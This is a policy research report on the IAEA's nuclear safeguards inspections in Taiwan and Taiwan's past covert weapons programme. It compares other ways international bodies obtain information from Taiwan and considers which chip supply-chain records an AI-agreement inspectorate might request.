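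Romania considered the visit "without a doubt, a violation" of the December resolution, but the embassy advised against raising it at the Board's next meeting. Beijing had not asked for that, and a recent speech by its UN delegate had convinced the Romanians that it was content to stay out of the IAEA for a while. They preferred to complain to Eklund privately and threaten to go to the Board if the inspections continued.

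### Beijing's refusal

Canada tried to persuade Beijing to accept the inspections. One of its diplomats in Vienna told the Romanians that his government would explain why they were necessary for the region's security, including China's. Beijing answered in late November, when a Chinese diplomat told the Romanian Embassy in Vienna that China would accept no further contact between the IAEA and Taiwan and no more inspections there.

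Canada had sought only Beijing's tacit approval, and Beijing refused, but the inspections continued. Beijing was not taking part in the IAEA, so it could not raise the matter there itself, and the one government ready to do so was waiting to be asked. The IAEA also had little to gain by stopping the inspections, since both the Secretariat and the Romanian embassy believed that doing so would not bring Beijing into the agency.

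The IAEA still had to be discreet. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), a collection of declassified American documents, describes pressure on the agency to end even its low-level contacts with Taipei. When Taipei tried to buy a plant for reprocessing spent fuel in 1972, one objection was that the plant would need constant and conspicuous inspection, whereas inspectors could visit a reactor occasionally without attracting much attention. Having inspectors at the plant more or less permanently might have forced the IAEA to cut all its ties with Taiwan.

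After the IAEA used the name "China, Republic of" in its annual report to the General Assembly, the Secretary-General issued a short addendum on 28 October 1977, the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). It reproduced the UN's standing note on treaties signed in China's name. The note includes Resolution 2758 and a message from Beijing's foreign minister, which the UN had received on 29 September 1972, less than four weeks before the inspection in Taiwan. The minister declared that any multilateral treaty Taipei had signed for China since 1 October 1949 was "illegal and null and void".

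By that logic, the trilateral agreement had never been valid. But the addendum dealt only with the name and did not ask the IAEA to stop inspections.

### Beijing as a member of the IAEA

Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, says that the members amended the agency's Statute that year to provide a Board seat for China. The amendment, which took effect in 1990, added one seat to those that the outgoing Board fills by designation each year.

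Beijing could now ask the Board to end the inspections, something Romania had only threatened to do in 1972. But the IAEA has never used its right to leave the trilateral agreement, and in 1998 it expanded its access in Taiwan. Beijing therefore either did not press the Board to end the arrangement or pressed and failed.

More likely, Beijing did not press its objections very hard, because the inspections were useful to it. One of Burr's documents shows that Chinese diplomats privately accused Washington in the 1970s of encouraging Taiwan's nuclear ambitions. In August 1998, Chinese state radio warned that a Taiwanese nuclear force would be "absolutely harmful". China and the United States even exchanged limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations", according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the US-based Institute for Science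 and International Security's summary of a book by its researchers.

Beijing feared a Taiwanese nuclear bomb, so it had good reason to leave the inspectors alone even though it objected to the agreement they worked under. Its tolerance of an AI inspectorate would also depend partly on how much it wanted the information.

### Taiwan's search for plutonium

Beijing's fears were justified, because Taiwan's leaders began to pursue nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear tests in the mid-1960s. In 1966 a historian with good contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was himself behind the effort. A year later Wu Ta-you, Chiang's science adviser, talked him out of a defence ministry plan to acquire the means to produce plutonium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*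 (1997), some people in the military later called Wu a traitor.

The military found other ways to continue. In 1969 Canada sold the military-controlled Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) the Taiwan Research Reactor, a 40-megawatt reactor of the same model that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. It started up in April 1973 under IAEA safeguards. Taiwan also used equipment from American, French, German and other suppliers to build a small reprocessing facility, a plutonium chemistry laboratory, and a fuel plant with twice the capacity the reactor needed.

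*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) reproduces a CIA estimate from November 1972. The CIA concluded that Taipei intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, and that the reactor would eventually supply enough plutonium for two weapons a year. But it doubted that Taipei would test or stockpile weapons, because doing so might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington.

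Taiwan needed a bigger reprocessing plant to separate plutonium in quantity, and in 1972 it tried to buy one from the French company Saint-Gobain. Rometsch, the IAEA's inspector general, learned of the negotiations from his own sources in the European nuclear industry rather than from an inspection. He raised the matter with Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor on the Board, who promised to advise the company to break off the talks. Rometsch was satisfied, and told the Americans that he could now leave the next inspection in Taiwan until October.

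Taipei then turned to the West German company Uhde for a plant. This time a West German diplomat told the State Department about the plan, in November 1972, and Washington put pressure on both governments. Taipei's nuclear officials described the plant as small, but other information suggested it could process 50 tons of fuel a year. In February 1973 the Americans learned that Uhde had backed out, and the next day Taiwan's foreign minister said his government would not buy a plant.

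### The discoveries of 1976 and 1977

The inspections first produced results in the summer of 1976, when Rometsch examined the research reactor and the facilities around it and made discoveries that raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work at INER. At about the same time, American embassies reported that Taiwan appeared to be negotiating for another reprocessing plant. In September the State Department, which said it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire the technology, demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son and by then premier, promised to stop.

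According to the Institute for Science and International Security's 1997 account, the IAEA set out to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities rather than rely on the promise, because Taipei had volunteered so little about its work on plutonium. The agency installed more cameras at the research reactor, examined the spent fuel, and checked Taiwan's declarations with particular care.

Early in 1977 an inspector discovered that the reactor's spent fuel pond had an exit port that the IAEA's safeguards did not cover. Fuel could have gone through it to a reprocessing laboratory without the agency's knowledge. Burr thinks the IAEA inspector was probably the person who reported this to a US official in Tokyo that March, though the name is blacked out in American documents. Inspectors blamed the gap on Taiwan's lack of cooperation rather than on the safeguards. They had not found any fuel missing.

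An American team had visited Taiwan a few weeks earlier, and its report deepened Washington's suspicions. Leonard Unger, the US ambassador, thought the report confirmed that INER was helping carry out an apparent government decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive.

The State Department's response on 26 March covered much more than the exit port. It demanded that Taiwan suspend the research reactor, give up all work that could lead to weapons-usable material, transfer its plutonium to the United States, and place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the cooperation agreement with Washington. Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan closed its "hot laboratory", which could have produced small amounts of plutonium, and shut down the reactor. Most of the institute's staff thought the shutdown was for routine maintenance.

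The demand about present and future facilities helps explain how the inventory came to cover Taiwan's whole nuclear programme. By December 1977 American diplomats were calling for an exchange of notes on the subject to be implemented quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the State Department's later view that Taipei had no clear obligation of this kind before 2014. The department may not have considered the confidential notes legally binding. Either way, Taipei had accepted wider coverage under direct American pressure after inspectors found a gap.

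### Where the inspectors did not reach

In the summer of 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology, which had close links with the military. Its director had not wanted the visit. The team's findings are heavily redacted and hard to assess, but they suggest that the institute may have had a secret programme to enrich uranium. Washington protested again, and in September Chiang, now president, gave a written assurance that Taiwan had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. A State Department intelligence briefing from about that time concluded that there was no evidence of a weapons development programme, although some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny.

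Burr's account does not credit the IAEA with this discovery. The agency inspected what was on Taiwan's list, so it is unsurprising that the lead came from a team that could ask to see a military institute.

Chiang had already complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but American visits continued after Washington withdrew recognition. A team went to Taiwan under the newly created AIT in May 1979 and found INER's staff highly cooperative.

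The cooperation did not last. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary, in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to reach the point where it could make nuclear weapons within three to six months. The military believed it could not hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that. The planned weapon would fit inside a modified fuel tank on an attack aircraft. Taiwan had decided against a full nuclear test, so its scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives.

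They were also secretly building a fairly large plant to separate plutonium. Inspectors could not detect most of this work by checking declared nuclear material, because simulations use no nuclear material and an unfinished reprocessing plant contains no plutonium to measure. The spent fuel at the research reactor was under safeguards, so inspectors might well have noticed if Taiwan had removed it, but perhaps not in time to stop a programme that needed only a few months.

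### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

Washington learned about this work from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant. He supplied information for six years, according to the publisher's description of *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the book on which the institute's summary is based. The CIA got him out of Taiwan in January 1988. His family left too, and he has never returned.

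The book concludes that the Americans probably had another source or sources on the programme in the 1970s. It disputes the assumption in some accounts that Chang was also informing then.

Soon after Chang disappeared, American officials visited INER and found a hot cell facility, shielded rooms where technicians can handle highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, according to Burr, but it had broken its earlier promises. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facility and close the research reactor for good. It also required President Lee Teng-hui, who had just succeeded Chiang, to sign a new pledge not to pursue nuclear weapons. Workers used 50 trucks and most of the island's daily concrete production to fill the secret reprocessing plant.

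The timing was partly due to politics in Taipei. Chiang was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. The book argues that the Reagan administration feared General Hau would try to seize power and order the production of weapons.

Washington also worked on removing the reactor's spent fuel and heavy water. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), a list of declassified State Department papers, includes several titles from 1986 and 1987 about shipping the spent fuel, so officials were already working on it before Chang left. Other titles, from May and June 1988, concern transferring the heavy water to the United States. Most of the dismantling took less than a year, but removing nearly all of the spent fuel took a few years.

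In the CNN report *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung credits Chang's information with leading the United States to press Taiwan to end the programme. This seems right for 1988, since there is little sign that an IAEA discovery set off the final confrontation. According to the institute's summary, the agency detected some of Taiwan's activities over the years but missed others, partly because the safeguards agreement was weak.

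### The environmental samples

The IAEA later re-examined Taiwan's past nuclear activities with better tools, including environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust from surfaces and analyse it for particles of nuclear material. This method can reveal work that ended years earlier.

In October 2004 the Associated Press, citing unnamed diplomats, reported that samples from Taiwan indicated that plutonium separation experiments had continued until about 20 years earlier. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan*, the State Department's spokesman confirmed that the IAEA was looking into Taiwan's nuclear history. Another American official cautioned that the experiments might have dated from the 1970s instead.

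Taiwan's nuclear regulator called the press report misleading. Its vice chairman told the Taipei Times (2004) that scientists had worked with plutonium several decades earlier to study its chemistry, when they thought a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides might serve as reactor fuel. He insisted these experiments were different from separating plutonium.

Taiwan's officials were less certain in private. *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, records a meeting in Seattle in November 2004. One of the officials admitted there that INER could not satisfactorily explain some samples, which suggested that nuclear activities might have taken place in the 1980s. Some of the people who knew what had happened were dead. The senior American at the meeting offered to look through 30 years of his own records and urged Taiwan to settle the matter quickly.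 The IAEA could not complete its evaluation of Taiwan's nuclear history until Taiwan did so.

The IAEA presumably resolved its questions within a couple of years, since its unbroken run of clean conclusions about Taiwan appears to begin with 2006. The samples allowed the IAEA to question Taipei about activities it had not declared at the time, which inspectors in the 1980s had been poorly placed to do. They did not prove that Taiwan had separated plutonium for a weapon.

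### How much the agreement achieved

The IAEA deserves a large share of the credit for detecting Taiwan's activities in the 1970s. Its agreements gave inspectors a regular reason to visit the research reactor, where they found the exit port. The Institute for Science and International Security, which often criticizes the agency, says the IAEA played a vital role in that decade. But much of the information came from elsewhere, including European embassies, businesses and visiting American teams. In the 1980s, Chang was the decisive source.

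The United States forced Taiwan to close down its programme. Washington made demands in 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988, and American experts went to Taiwan to make sure it complied. The IAEA's Board could also penalise a breach, but Taiwan was no longer a member, so it had no membership or vote to lose. It had far more to fear from the United States, which supplied its enriched uranium, sold it arms and was its main protector against China. The institute reaches much the same judgement in its summary, that Taiwan gave up its programme because it could not resist American pressure.

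The agreement was still needed, because American pressure worked better when Washington had a specific complaint. Before he delivered the demands of March 1977, Unger asked the State Department what he should say if Chiang wanted to see the evidence. An inspector's finding at a declared reactor is much easier to present to a suspect government than a report from an informant who still works there. Taiwan could also hide less once it had accepted regular visits, cameras and checks on its fuel.

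The agreement by itself, however, did little to prevent secret nuclear work. Taipei resumed that work in the 1980s even though inspectors were in the country, a list of safeguarded items was on file in Vienna, and Taiwan had already given Washington several written promises. Inside information and Taiwan's dependence on the United States together stopped it. An AI inspectorate could copy the inspections, but it could not assume the same dependence. The United States could threaten to withhold reactor fuel with little harm to itself, whereas any threat that disrupted production at TSMC would also hurt the American companies that buy its chips.

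## How other international bodies take information from Taiwan

Few international bodies have an arrangement with Taiwan like the trilateral agreement. Some have created forms of membership that do not require statehood, and others admitted Taiwan for a few years because Beijing agreed. Where neither was possible, Taiwan has followed the rules anyway and sent its reports to those willing to read them, usually the United States.

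### A customs territory in the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts as members states and any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade policy. Taiwan qualifies because it sets its own tariffs, regardless of who is sovereign over it. In 1990 it applied to the WTO's predecessor as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists the islands its customs service covers. Its economics minister signed the accession protocol in Doha in November 2001. Membership took effect on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China's, because the members had agreed a decade earlier that China should enter first.

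Taiwan has the same duties as any other WTO member. It must notify the others of its subsidies, import licensing and technical standards, submit to regular reviews of its trade policy, and answer complaints before dispute panels. In return, it receives everyone else's notifications, including China's, and can bring complaints of its own.

The WTO also has a separate agreement with Taiwan because Taiwan is excluded from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Trade rules rely on the IMF to oversee restrictions on currency and payments, so a WTO member outside the IMF must accept equivalent duties by signing a special exchange agreement. Taiwan's agreement requires "Chinese Taipei" to consult the WTO immediately after it introduces or tightens capital controls. If it restricts payments to protect its economy, it must begin consultations in good faith.

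WTO membership has not ended the arguments over Taiwan's name. In March 2026 Cameroon, the host of the WTO's ministerial conference, issued Taiwanese delegates visas that listed their nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". The *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), from Taiwan's WTO delegation, called this an unlawful departure from the practice at earlier conferences and announced that Taiwan would not attend. Taiwan lost little beyond its say at that meeting, because its rights and duties as a member did not depend on attending.

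### An economy in APEC

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls its 21 members "economies". Taiwan joined as Chinese Taipei in 1991, together with China and Hong Kong, on terms that South Korea negotiated as that year's chair. Under these terms and the practice that followed, Taiwan's foreign minister does not attend, and its president sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting. When the leaders first met, in Seattle in 1993, the head of Taiwan's economic planning council went in place of President Lee Teng-hui.

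APEC's commitments are voluntary. Members announce their own plans, report on them and comment on one another's, so each member both gives and receives information, but nobody can demand it.

The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, another regional body, examines its members much more closely. *Taiwan's Export Control System* (Hanham, Dill and colleagues, 2017) notes that Taiwan belongs to the group, also as Chinese Taipei, and that the group evaluated it in 2007. In these evaluations, assessors from other members visit, question officials and banks, and publish a report with ratings. The group published another report on Taiwan in 2019. Taiwan has therefore let in foreign reviewers for purposes other than nuclear safeguards, under a name that Beijing tolerates.

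### A fishing entity in the Pacific

Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets, so limits on tuna catches would have little effect if they did not apply to it. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement made it possible to include Taiwan by allowing for "fishing entities" as well as states. *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries* (Chen 2014) explains that, in practice, fishing entities take part through separate regional organisations.

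According to a treaty document from the U.S. Congress (2005), the western and central Pacific was the last major area of extensive fishing for migratory species without a regional fisheries management organisation. Governments negotiated a convention to create one, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), and adopted the convention in Honolulu on 4 September 2000. Taiwan took part in the negotiations but could not sign the convention as a state.

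Chinese Taipei instead signed a one-page document the next day, the WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). In it, the conference "invites Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity", and Chinese Taipei "declares its intent" to agree to be bound by the convention's regime once it has met its own legal requirements. The document has signature blocks only for Chinese Taipei and the chairman of the conference, so no government had to sign alongside Taipei. New Zealand keeps the original in its treaty archives and sends certified copies to Taipei and to the states that signed the convention.

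Under an annex to the convention, a fishing entity that has agreed to be bound takes part in the Commission's work, including its decisions, and must comply with the same obligations as the states. Either side can take a dispute involving the fishing entity to binding arbitration. These provisions apply only for the purposes of the convention, so a government can accept Taiwan's commitments on tuna without conceding anything about Taiwan's status.

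The WCPFC describes its membership as 25 countries, including China, and one fishing entity, Taiwan, which it marks with an asterisk. Taiwan sends specialists, and a director from its Fisheries Agency led the delegation to the Commission's 21st session.

Taiwan reports its catches and also lets the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) track its fishing boats. In April 2009 the Commission recorded a written authorisation for 84 vessels flagged to Chinese Taipei (WCPFC 2009). It allowed the Commission to load an identifying code onto each vessel's satellite terminal, which lets a monitoring centre collect the vessel's position directly. According to a WCPFC (2026) work plan, the Commission's compliance committee checks whether members have kept the rules and considers which vessels belong on its list of illegal fishing boats.

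Inspectors can also board boats on the high seas. The Commission's boarding rules apply between a state and a fishing entity only once that state has notified the Commission that it accepts this. Each government can therefore decide whether it and Taiwan may inspect each other's boats. These inspections happen at sea, so no foreign official has to enter Taiwan.

Other fisheries bodies have adapted the same idea, with limits. In the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC), Taiwan can vote but cannot hold the chair or vice-chair, which are reserved for states that are parties to the convention (Taipei Times, 2013). The NPFC's *Fishing Vessel Authority* page lists Taiwan's Fisheries Agency as the contact for Chinese Taipei's boats. In 2019, the Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, adopted a resolution that names Chinese Taipei as the only fishing entity to have gained cooperating status before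 10 July 2013. A fishing entity that gained the status later cannot claim the same rights, so governments that worry about other unrecognised territories have less reason to object.

The Atlantic commission has also punished a participant that is not a state. In 2005 it found that Taiwanese boats had been disguising where they caught bigeye tuna, and it cut Taiwan's catch limit for the following year by more than two-thirds. Taipei accepted the cut and scrapped part of its fleet. Taiwan had a quota that the commission could reduce, but it has no comparable stake in the IAEA.

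### Guests with Beijing's consent

Taiwan's access to the World Health Organization (WHO) was much weaker. From 2009 to 2016, the WHO's Director-General wrote each year to invite Taiwan's health minister to send a delegation to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of members. Each letter covered only one meeting. Taiwan attended as an observer under the name Chinese Taipei and could speak but not vote.

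The letters came because Beijing allowed them. Ma Ying-jeou, who became Taiwan's president in 2008, accepted the "1992 consensus", a formula by which both sides say there is one China. In Taipei's version, each side may define that one China differently. Tsai Ing-wen, who won the presidency in January 2016, did not endorse the formula. The invitation for May 2016 arrived late and, for the first time, cited Resolution 2758 and the one-China principle. No invitation came in 2017, and Beijing said the political basis for Taiwan's attendance no longer existed.

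Even when relations were good, WHO staff could not deal freely with Taiwan. The WHO signed an unpublished memorandum with Beijing in 2005, and leaked guidelines for applying it required staff to get the Chinese mission's clearance for technical contacts with Taiwan. In a leaked internal memo from 2010, the WHO told staff to call the island "Taiwan, Province of China" in WHO documents, at a time when Taiwan's delegates sat behind a "Chinese Taipei" sign.

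Civil aviation followed the same pattern, though Taiwan was invited only once. Taiwan's air traffic controllers manage the Taipei Flight Information Region, a busy block of East Asian airspace, but Taiwan has had no seat in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) since 1971. In July 2013 a new American law required the State Department to seek observer status for Taiwan. That September the president of ICAO's Council invited the head of Taiwan's Civil Aeronautics Administration to the organisation's assembly in Montreal as his guest, a lower status than observer. Beijing said it had suggested the invitation.

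The assembly meets every three years. Tsai had taken office by the next one, in 2016, and ICAO did not invite Taiwan. Its spokesman said that the organisation followed the UN's one-China policy and that nobody had made arrangements like those of 2013.

Neither arrangement gave the host body a right to information from Taiwan. Taipei still had a strong reason to cooperate, since good conduct was its best argument for another invitation. But the decision to invite Taiwan again depended on an election there and Beijing's reaction to the result, and Taiwan's conduct in Geneva or Montreal made no difference.

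### The email of 31 December 2019

Taiwan kept one link to the WHO after 2016, through its Centers for Disease Control. Under the International Health Regulations, the rules for reporting outbreaks, each state names an office that the WHO can contact at any hour. The WHO accepted the Centers for Disease Control as a contact point in 2009, although Taiwan was not a party to the regulations.

The Centers used this link on 31 December 2019 to send the WHO a short email, after seeing online reports of an outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan. They wrote that, according to that day's news, "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases were reported in Wuhan", and that the local health authorities did not believe they were SARS, the disease that had killed hundreds of people in 2003. They added that "the samples are still under examination, and cases have been isolated for treatment", and asked the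 WHO to share any relevant information.

According to Taipei, the WHO replied only that it had passed the message on to its experts. Taiwan sent a similar query to China's disease control centre and received a press release. That same day, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms.

The email became controversial in the spring of 2020, when Taiwan's vice president, the epidemiologist Chen Chien-jen, said that Taiwan had warned the WHO about transmission between people and that the WHO had not shared the warning. The WHO answered that the email did not mention transmission between people. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in April that Taiwan had only asked for clarification, as others had, and that the first report had come from Wuhan. Taiwan then published the email. Its officials argued that "atypical pneumonia" was a familiar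 term for SARS, and that any public health professional would understand why doctors isolate patients.

The WHO is right that the email contains no explicit warning, and Taiwan had no patients or samples of its own to report on. The WHO's office in China had also found the Wuhan health commission's announcement that day, so the email was probably not decisive. Taiwan's reading is fair too, because isolating patients does suggest that doctors feared contagion, but Taiwan hinted at this when it could have stated it outright.

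The regulations gave Taiwan little claim to more than an acknowledgement. They let the WHO consider reports from any source and require it to assess them, but it must then raise them with the state where the outbreak is supposedly happening, in this case China. Its duty to share what it learns is to the states that are parties to the regulations. Taiwan's information could therefore reach Beijing without Taipei being entitled to an answer. Chen also complained that nothing Taiwan submitted appeared on the internal website where governments share information about outbreaks.

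### Following the chemical weapons rules from outside

Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no category like the fishing entity. Members must declare certain industrial chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to a 2013 document from its government, Taiwan has wanted to take part since 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons* reports that Taiwan's defence ministry promised in December 1998 to follow the convention's rules despite not being a member.

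Taiwan had a commercial reason to cooperate, because the convention restricts trade with non-parties. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk, and since April 2000 it has barred parties from supplying non-parties with Schedule 2 chemicals. The Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li expected a ban on Schedule 3 chemicals to follow in 2002 and listed pesticides, plastics, dyes and paints among the industries that might suffer.

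The second ban did not happen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (1999), still in force in August 2026, American companies may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party if its government certifies the purchase. The certificate must list the types and quantities of chemicals, their end use, and each user's name and address. The government must also certify that the convention allows the use and that the buyer will not pass the chemicals on. The exporter must send a copy of the certificate to the US Commerce Department within seven days of shipping.

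The rules name three Taiwanese agencies that may issue these certificates, including the Hsinchu science park administration. The United States thus accepts official statements from agencies of a government it does not recognise. The US list of parties to the convention states that China includes Macau for this purpose but does not mention Taiwan.

The OPCW learns a little about Taiwan from Taiwan's trading partners. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical they export to each country, so their figures should include exports to Taiwan. The figures do not cover what Taiwan makes and uses at home. Taiwan's 2013 document lists the economics ministry as the national authority for the convention, but the row for reports to the OPCW is blank.

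Inspectors also cannot clear Taiwan of suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists noted persistent reports of a Taiwanese chemical weapons programme, though the defence ministry denied having one. A 2006 cable from the American Institute in Taiwan describes, under the heading "Japan Suspects Taiwan Developing Chemical Weapons", how Taipei asked Japan that March to support some form of Taiwanese participation in the convention. If Taiwan had no such weapons, OPCW inspections would have been the obvious way to show it.

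Beijing has said that it wants the Chemical Weapons Convention to apply in Taiwan, and around 2011 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to seek "a proper solution" under the one-China principle. It may have had in mind the arrangement for Hong Kong and Macau, which submit their declarations to the OPCW through the central government (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). Taipei could hardly accept that, since it would be reporting to Beijing on its own chemical industry.

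The OPCW's staff would also find it hard to improvise a separate arrangement for Taiwan. China's delegation to the OPCW (2025) said that China was the second-largest contributor to the organisation's budget and paid more than 20% of it. In a March 2026 statement, China's delegation to the OPCW (2026) accused Japan's prime minister of crossing a "red line" with remarks about Taiwan. China was also a founding party to the chemical convention, whereas the IAEA had made its agreements with Taipei before Beijing joined.

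### A Security Council report for Washington

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. The UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* says the resolution called on all states to report within six months on their laws and controls. *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (Kassenova, 2011) points out that Taiwan was not bound by the resolution because it was not a UN member. Taiwan was a busy port and a major producer of equipment that weapons programmes could use.

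The United States asked Taiwan for the report a week after the deadline, at the Seattle meeting where officials also discussed the IAEA's environmental samples. According to the cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, Alex Burkart of the State Department acknowledged that Taiwan was not formally part of the reporting process. He said the United States would like Taiwan to prepare a report consistent with the resolution, which the two sides "could" exchange bilaterally. He handed over the resolution, the UN's guidelines and a copy of Britain's report, which he suggested as a model because it was 14 pages long, while the American report was 60.

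The report existed by the following summer. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Response to Export Control Gameplan Demarche* (2005) calls it a fairly detailed description of Taiwan's export controls, so American officials had evidently read it. The institute proposed a "peer review" using the UN committee's method for other countries. It hoped the link to the UN would give Taiwan's leaders "political cover" to tighten controls by executive order, without waiting for the legislature.

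According to the same cable, Taiwan's trade bureau kept its files only in Chinese and had no consistent way of spelling names in the Latin alphabet. A company could therefore appear under several spellings, and might not use any of them itself.

The American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Agrees to Export Control Gameplan in NP Talks* (2005) describes an American delegation's visit to Taipei in August 2005. The delegation warned that Taiwanese industry would face either new controls on trade with Iran and North Korea or restricted trade with the United States. Taiwan's customs service admitted that it had never fully enforced a licensing rule for sensitive goods passing through its ports and had not been collecting the data it needed to do so. Taipei agreed to consult American agencies, through the institute, before licensing any cargo bound for Iran or North Korea, and to tell them its final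 decision in each case.

That October the head of Taiwan's export control task force asked whether his bureau might post licence applications on a secure website, where the US Commerce Department could read and comment on them. The American Institute in Taiwan passed the question to Washington in *Taiwan Export Control Non-Pro Follow-Up* (2005), which also records that Taiwan had hoped to present its Resolution 1540 report at an APEC seminar in Hawaii. Although Taiwan was a full member of APEC, the report's link to a UN resolution made this awkward, and the official said his government understood the difficulty it might cause the United States and would not insist.

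These accounts come from leaked American cables, but material published by Taiwan supports part of them. The 2013 document from Taiwan's government, on its nuclear regulator's website, is a table of Taiwan's laws. It follows the standard form that the UN committee uses for each state, and it cites pages of a longer report. It also includes the committee's notice that such tables are prepared under the committee's direction, though the committee presumably had no part in this one, which is headed "State: Republic of China (Taiwan)".

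The table shows that Taipei wrote a report to the UN's specification, but not that it gave the report to Washington. Huang's (黃) essay on the same website, *聯合國安理會第 1540 決議案與核子保安* (2010), describes a related request at the 2010 nuclear talks in Idaho. The Americans suggested orally that each side review the other's national report on protecting nuclear facilities, but the written record mentions only an American offer of training. Huang urged Taiwan to have its Resolution 1540 report ready whether or not the two sides exchanged reports, which suggests that the earlier version was out of date.

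Taiwan follows other rules in the same way. It publishes national reports for two nuclear safety conventions that it cannot join. It belongs to none of the four main groups of states that coordinate controls on sensitive exports, but it bases its own control list on theirs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. The Standard's *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual use technology* reported that the economics ministry cited an obligation to stop the spread of weapons when it proposed adding quantum computers and advanced semiconductor equipment to its lists.

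Taiwan receives less information than it supplies. Members of the export control groups tell one another which licences they have refused and which buyers look suspicious. Kassenova notes that Taiwan does not take part in these exchanges and has no access to Interpol's police communications system. Hanham and colleagues add that Taiwan cannot use the IAEA's database on nuclear trafficking, even to report its own cases. Taiwanese officials told them that this isolation makes it harder to persuade companies to accept controls, and many smaller firms believe that mainland China will export whatever they do not.

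### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with the nuclear inspections. The last column concerns Beijing's consent to Taiwan's continued participation, not any part Beijing played in the original terms.

| Method | Name used | Legal force | Access for inspectors | Dependence on Beijing's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Republic of China in the 1971 agreement; "Taiwan, China" in a recent IAEA report | Binding | Routine and unannounced visits in Taiwan | None; inspections continue over its objections |
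| WTO membership | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu; "Chinese Taipei" for short | Binding, with dispute panels | Policy reviews, no inspections | None, though a host country can obstruct attendance |
| APEC membership | Chinese Taipei | Voluntary | None | Low; entry terms limit who attends |
| Pacific tuna commission | Chinese Taipei, a fishing entity | Binding, with arbitration | Satellite tracking and boarding at sea | None |
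| World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | Chinese Taipei | None; a new invitation each year | None | Complete |
| ICAO assembly, 2013 | Chinese Taipei | None; one invitation | None | Complete |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, followed from outside | Taiwan, in American export rules | Taiwan's own law and suppliers' conditions | None | None to comply; decisive in practice for any formal role |
| Resolution 1540 report | Republic of China (Taiwan) | Voluntary, under American pressure | None | None |

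## Which chip records to request and who may release them

An AI inspectorate would have to decide which records it wanted before choosing among these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, tracking AI chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so a government could cheat by spreading a training run over small sites that are hard to detect.

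Much of the paperwork for tracking chips is in Taiwan. TSMC and its partners hold the most detailed records, and the government has files on exports.

### The records and their holders

| Record | Holder | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer orders by customer and design | TSMC | Who ordered each chip, and in what quantity |
| Wafer output | TSMC | How many wafers of each design left each fab |
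| Yields and scrap | TSMC | How many working dies the wafers produced, and how many TSMC discarded |
| Advanced packaging volumes | TSMC and outside packaging firms | How many finished chips there were |
| Server production and deliveries | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | How many chips went into servers, and who bought them |
| Customs declarations | Customs Administration | What left Taiwan, and its declared destination |
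| Export permits | International Trade Administration | The declared buyer and use of controlled goods |

The customer named on a wafer order may not be the company that ends up with the chips. TSMC made dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo that later turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. Lin (2026), in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, counts this among the cases that show the limits of leaving companies to police themselves. An inspectorate would need to identify the design as well as the customer, so that it could match a chip found elsewhere to its original order.

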